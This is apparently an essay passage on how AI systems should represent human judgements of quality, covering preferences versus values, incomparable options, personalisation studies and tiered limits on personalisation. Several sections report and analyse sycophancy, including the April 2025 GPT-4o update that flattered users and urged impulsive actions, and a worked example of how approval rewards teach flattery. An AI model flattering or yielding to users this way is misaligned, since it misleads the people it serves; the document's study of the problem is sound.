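Even validity depends on a standard, but that standard is a set of axioms, not a person. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. In hyperbolic geometry, which replaces one of those axioms, they add up to less. The 180-degree result still follows from Euclid's axioms for everyone, including people who prefer hyperbolic geometry.

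Whether food is "too salty" can also depend on facts about a person other than their taste. Suppose a bowl of soup contains 3 grams of salt and a doctor has told a patient to eat no more than 2 grams per meal. The soup is too salty for that patient even if the patient loves it, but a system trained only on the patient's ratings would then recommend it.

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates. Laughter is good evidence that a joke is funny but poor evidence that it hurts nobody. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warns that if most annotators are insensitive to, say, antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their pooled harm ratings will almost certainly cause harm. It suggests, as Fleisig and colleagues do, choosing annotators whom the harm would affect most. Their ratings are evidence of whether a joke hurts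 people, but they don't settle how much hurt a good joke can excuse. People disagree about this as they do about taste, but they also give each other reasons, and many would deny that the answer depends on who is asked.

A system has to score the two parts of a mixed verdict separately. Suppose essay A gets 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for confident prose, while essay B gets 3 and 8. A reader who weights accuracy at 0.2 and confidence at 1 would score A at 5.8 and B at 8.6. "You would enjoy B more" is a fair prediction, but "B is better argued" is false whatever the reader's weights. The accuracy scores have to come from checking the essays. Raters are an unreliable substitute, since even the language models in the *JudgeProfile* study often disagreed about which response was more accurate.

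### Do ratings leave out the reasons?

In *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, the AI researcher Andre Ye (writing as andreiski) objects that modelling who thinks what leaves out why they think it. Ye co-wrote the roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues, which described three ways for a system to represent people who disagree, and now sees covering the range of opinions as only a start.

Ye compares two arguments for free will. In one, a person raises a hand, feels like the author of the action, calls that feeling undeniable and concludes that free will exists. In the other, the freedom that matters is the ability to act on one's own reasons without compulsion, which people can have even if earlier physical events determine everything they do. A system that records only positions would classify both as "yes". But Ye expects most people to find the second argument better, because it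 identifies a specific worry and addresses it. Likewise, a therapist who tells a client that some people would leave their partner and others would stay does not help the client decide.

The obvious objection is that philosophers have argued about free will for centuries without agreeing. Ye borrows an answer from the philosopher David Chalmers, who points out that a reasonable person can usually deny one of an argument's premises. The disagreement then moves to that premise, which people can examine, so it can last a long time without being arbitrary.

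People also argue about the standards themselves. Feminist critics showed how the literary canon, the works a culture treats as essential, had excluded women, and postcolonial critics showed how Western canons had helped justify colonial power. Syllabuses changed as a result. A system trained on an earlier generation of professors would have predicted their verdicts accurately and offered no reason to revise them. Ye accepts that institutions and historical circumstances also shape canons, so a change in the canon doesn't prove that the better argument won. But it would be odd to call the whole episode a shift in taste.

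This objection counts against a system that only predicts ratings, but it doesn't rule out one that reports a standard and also argues about it. Such a system might say, "The editors on this panel would reject the story because nothing happens in it. By that rule they would also reject much of Chekhov, so they may want to make an exception." The editors can check the prediction, and anyone can assess the argument, whether or not they share the editors' taste. The standard is also easier to criticise when it is stated than when critics have only a pooled score of 3.4.

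The reply has limits. A system's arguments also come from training, and if raters rewarded it for sounding convincing, it may produce arguments that are persuasive but bad. It should therefore set out its reasons so that a reader can check them, and keep them separate from the forecast. The forecast will also go out of date if the argument convinces the editors that plotless stories can be good, because their old ratings will no longer represent their standard. The developer will then have to collect new ones.

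### Preferences and values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise treating people's preferences as their values. A preference only ranks one option above another. Suppose two readers prefer story A to story B, one because A is honest about grief and the other because A is short. Their recorded preferences are identical, but they would probably choose differently between a long, honest story and a short, sentimental one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a system needs to learn those values and reasons to predict new choices in a way that people would endorse.

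Rater-vector methods help somewhat by learning a weight for each quality. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that combining the weighted qualities into a single total assumes people can always trade one value against another. This approach also treats "helpful" or "novel" as simple features, when judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what somebody was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it.

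They also point out that many of the ratings that developers call preferences are really judgements of how well a response meets a given standard. Mixing up the two can lead to bad decisions. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. This doesn't settle whether the chatbot should do it, and the copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

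Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train a system to meet the standards of its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. A general assistant would have to act as a good assistant does, respecting a person's values, admitting uncertainty about them and refusing to harm others. Developers would still learn this standard from human judgements, but would treat them as evidence of what good assistance is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to make trade-offs. Predicting which story a subscriber would enjoy seems to be a task of this kind.

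In a February 2025 talk summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argued that AI developers make two mistakes about values, one of which is to pursue a value through a stand-in that isn't itself a value. A hiring system might look for the best candidate by matching CVs to those of current staff, and so mark down people who merely differ from them. User approval can fail as a stand-in for quality in the same way. Chang wants small, specialised systems that process facts about values directly. This seems unlikely to avoid the problem entirely, since a fact such as "this candidate is reliable" has to reach the system through a measurement or somebody's judgement.

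The other mistake is to assume that of any two options, one must be better or they must be equal. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, uses the example of chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream. The interviewer couldn't say which was better, but the two didn't seem equal either. If they were equal, a slightly bigger scoop should make the ice cream the better option, but often it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". A reward model can't represent this, because the difference between two scores is always positive, negative or zero.

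Chang thinks that a system should recognise these hard choices and leave them to people, who can make one option right for them by committing to it. A system that always picks a winner takes that opportunity away. Chang says that this requires a fundamental redesign, but part of it may be simpler. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention models that give each option a range instead of a single score. If the pudding scores 6 to 9 and the ice cream 7 to 8, the ranges overlap and the system can decline to rank them. The ranges still overlap if a bigger scoop of ice cream scores 7.2 to 8.2. But a wide range may also mean that the system has too little data, in which case it should ask more questions before calling the choice hard.

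### From predicting approval to seeking it

A system trained only to predict ratings is not rewarded for flattery. If a user would give a reply 2 out of 5, predicting 5 is an error. The incentive changes when a developer uses the predictions as the reward for training a chatbot to write replies. Suppose a user submits an essay with a flaw in its argument. An honest reply would get a thumbs-up 60% of the time and a flattering one 80% of the time. Even if the predictor gets both figures right, a chatbot trained to maximise approval learns to flatter.

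Researchers call this sycophancy. Developers usually combine approval with other rewards that hold it in check, but the balance can tip suddenly. Say that a separate measure of quality gives the honest reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. If approval has a weight w and quality has the rest, the total rewards are

honest: 0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w = 0.9 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w = 0.6 + 0.2w.

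The honest reply wins as long as the weight w is below 0.6, so raising w from 0.3 to 0.5 doesn't change which reply wins, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 does.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

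The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

User ratings also affected the decision to release the model. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was probably real, but the experts were judging something different. User feedback also helped to reveal the problem within days of the full release, so the episode doesn't show that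 developers should ignore it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account gives measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes.

One remedy in the earlier account was more personalisation, on the grounds that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. Letting users choose a blunt personality could help those who want one. But a reward learned from one person's thumbs-up ratings creates the same incentive to flatter, and gives the model better information about what that person likes to hear.

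Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested what happens when a model knows more about its user. They generated 500 imaginary users with random ages, jobs and personality traits. Nine language models then answered the same questions with and without a description of one of these users, and an LLM judge compared the two replies. If the description made no difference, the personalised reply would show more of any given quality 50% of the time. The actual averages were:

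| Task | More emotional validation | More hedging or deference | More acceptance of the user's framing or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Judging the user's conduct | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Debating the user | – | – | 70% |

Personalised replies were warmer in both tasks where the researchers measured warmth, but personalisation affected the models' independence differently depending on their role. As advisers, models with personalisation challenged the user's account of the problem more often. When they judged users whom a Reddit forum had found at fault, knowing about the user didn't shift the blame. In debates they became more open to the user's opinion, although the user gave no reasons and said only "I strongly agree" or "I strongly disagree". Neutral text in place of the user description had no such effect on the one model tested this way, so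 longer prompts don't seem to explain the result.

Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates in which one model played both sides. The defender didn't abandon its position significantly more often when given a description of its opponent, but it abandoned it more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience. Some of that may be reasonable, since experience can be evidence. However, the same tactic also led the model to drop a user's long-term goal in favour of what the user wanted at that moment.

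The more independent advice isn't necessarily good. The models often challenged a user's account by attributing the problem to the user's traits, which the researchers had assigned at random. Telling an anxious person that anxiety is the real problem is independent but may be wrong. The users were also imaginary and a language model did the scoring, so the study doesn't show how real people would react. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they dealt with the models came mainly from repeated use, though personalisation did affect their attitudes and behaviour in seeking advice and sharing information.

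*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored user profiles to more agreement with those users, but found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers haven't drawn a clear line between flattery and personalisation. One possible line comes from splitting mixed verdicts into what depends on the rater and what holds for everyone. A system can adapt its tone, length and examples to the user, but its findings about what holds for everyone should stay the same. A developer can test this by submitting the same essay under two profiles, a proud author and a self-critical one. If the system mentions a hole in the argument only to the self-critical author, it is flattering the proud one.

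This test works less well for values. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember their users, separates agreement with false statements from agreement with exaggerated claims about values. A developer can check the false statements against the facts, but somebody first has to decide which claims about values are exaggerated.

### Limits that hold for every user

Some requests should get the same answer whoever makes them. A user's approval can settle which stories that user should read, but it can't settle what the system may do to other people. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three tiers of rules, in which a lower tier can't override a higher one:

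1. The law forbids some things outright, such as incitement to genocide or child abuse material.
2. The company or community that provides the model sets further limits, for instance on political extremism.
3. Users decide the rest, such as the style of replies, how difficult they are to read and what the model remembers.

They argue for limits because personalisation could harm users as well as others. A model that adapts completely to its user could reinforce that person's biases and encourage dependence, and millions of such models could divide a society further. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), which made an earlier version of the argument, distinguished adapting to what users know, to how they like replies written and to their ideology. Most people would accept a model that shortens its answers to suit a user, but many would object if it adopted the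 user's racism.

These limits apply mainly to what a system does or endorses. A moderator may have good reason to ask how members of an extremist forum would rate a piece of propaganda, and the system can predict their ratings without endorsing the propaganda. But a propagandist could use the same prediction to improve the text, so a provider may still want to restrict who can ask for one.

It is harder to decide who should set the limits. Laws have some public authority, but they differ between countries, and a government that bans criticism of itself could use the top tier for censorship. The second tier gives companies wide discretion. Kirk and colleagues expect providers to differ, so that one might allow far-right or far-left models while another permits only centrist ones. Users who dislike one company's rules can go elsewhere, which protects minority views but also lets people escape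 sensible restrictions. Kirk and colleagues complain that a few developers and typically fewer than 100 paid raters have dictated the norms for everyone else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to agree on its standards. Such agreement would give the limits more legitimacy, but someone would have to decide who has a stake and what happens when the stakeholders can't agree. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring democratic feedback into ChatGPT's defaults. By Coyne's test, such feedback would have authority only if it were representative and binding.

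### What an indexed verdict should disclose

Papers on aligning AI with human values often leave out whose values they use. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 widely cited papers, all from 2024 or earlier, and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters. These figures are approximate, since the reviewers agreed only 64% of the time about the size of the rater pool and didn't resolve every disagreement.

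Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computational Hermeneutics* that an AI system's perspective should be clearly identified as a specific one. For a verdict about quality, that means disclosing at least three things.

The system should say whose standard it is using, including who the raters were, when they gave their ratings and what question they answered. "Readers" is too vague if the raters were 40 subscribers to one magazine. The system should also disclose when the verdict is for an audience other than the raters, or when a language model supplied the ratings.

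The system should say how much evidence supports a forecast, because one labelled "you" might rest on 200 of the user's own ratings or on none. It should also say whether the raters judged this item or only similar ones.

An AI system's judgement of how sure it is should not be made relative to a rater. Its uncertainty and the disagreement among raters need separate figures. If 24 of 40 randomly chosen subscribers give a story 4 or more, the best estimate is that 60% of all subscribers would do so, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. More ratings would shrink the margin of error but would not reduce the disagreement among subscribers.

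A complete verdict on the story could still be short: "Of 40 subscribers who read this in November, 24 gave it 4 or more for enjoyment, so we expect between 45% and 75% of subscribers to do the same. We have no ratings from you. Whatever your taste, the dates in the plot contradict each other."

If nobody has rated the item, the system's confidence has to come from its past record. When it was 80% sure that a reader would like a story, the reader should have liked it about 80% of the time. A developer can check this separately for each group of readers the system names, using ratings the system hasn't seen, because a system can be well calibrated for casual readers but badly overconfident about editors.
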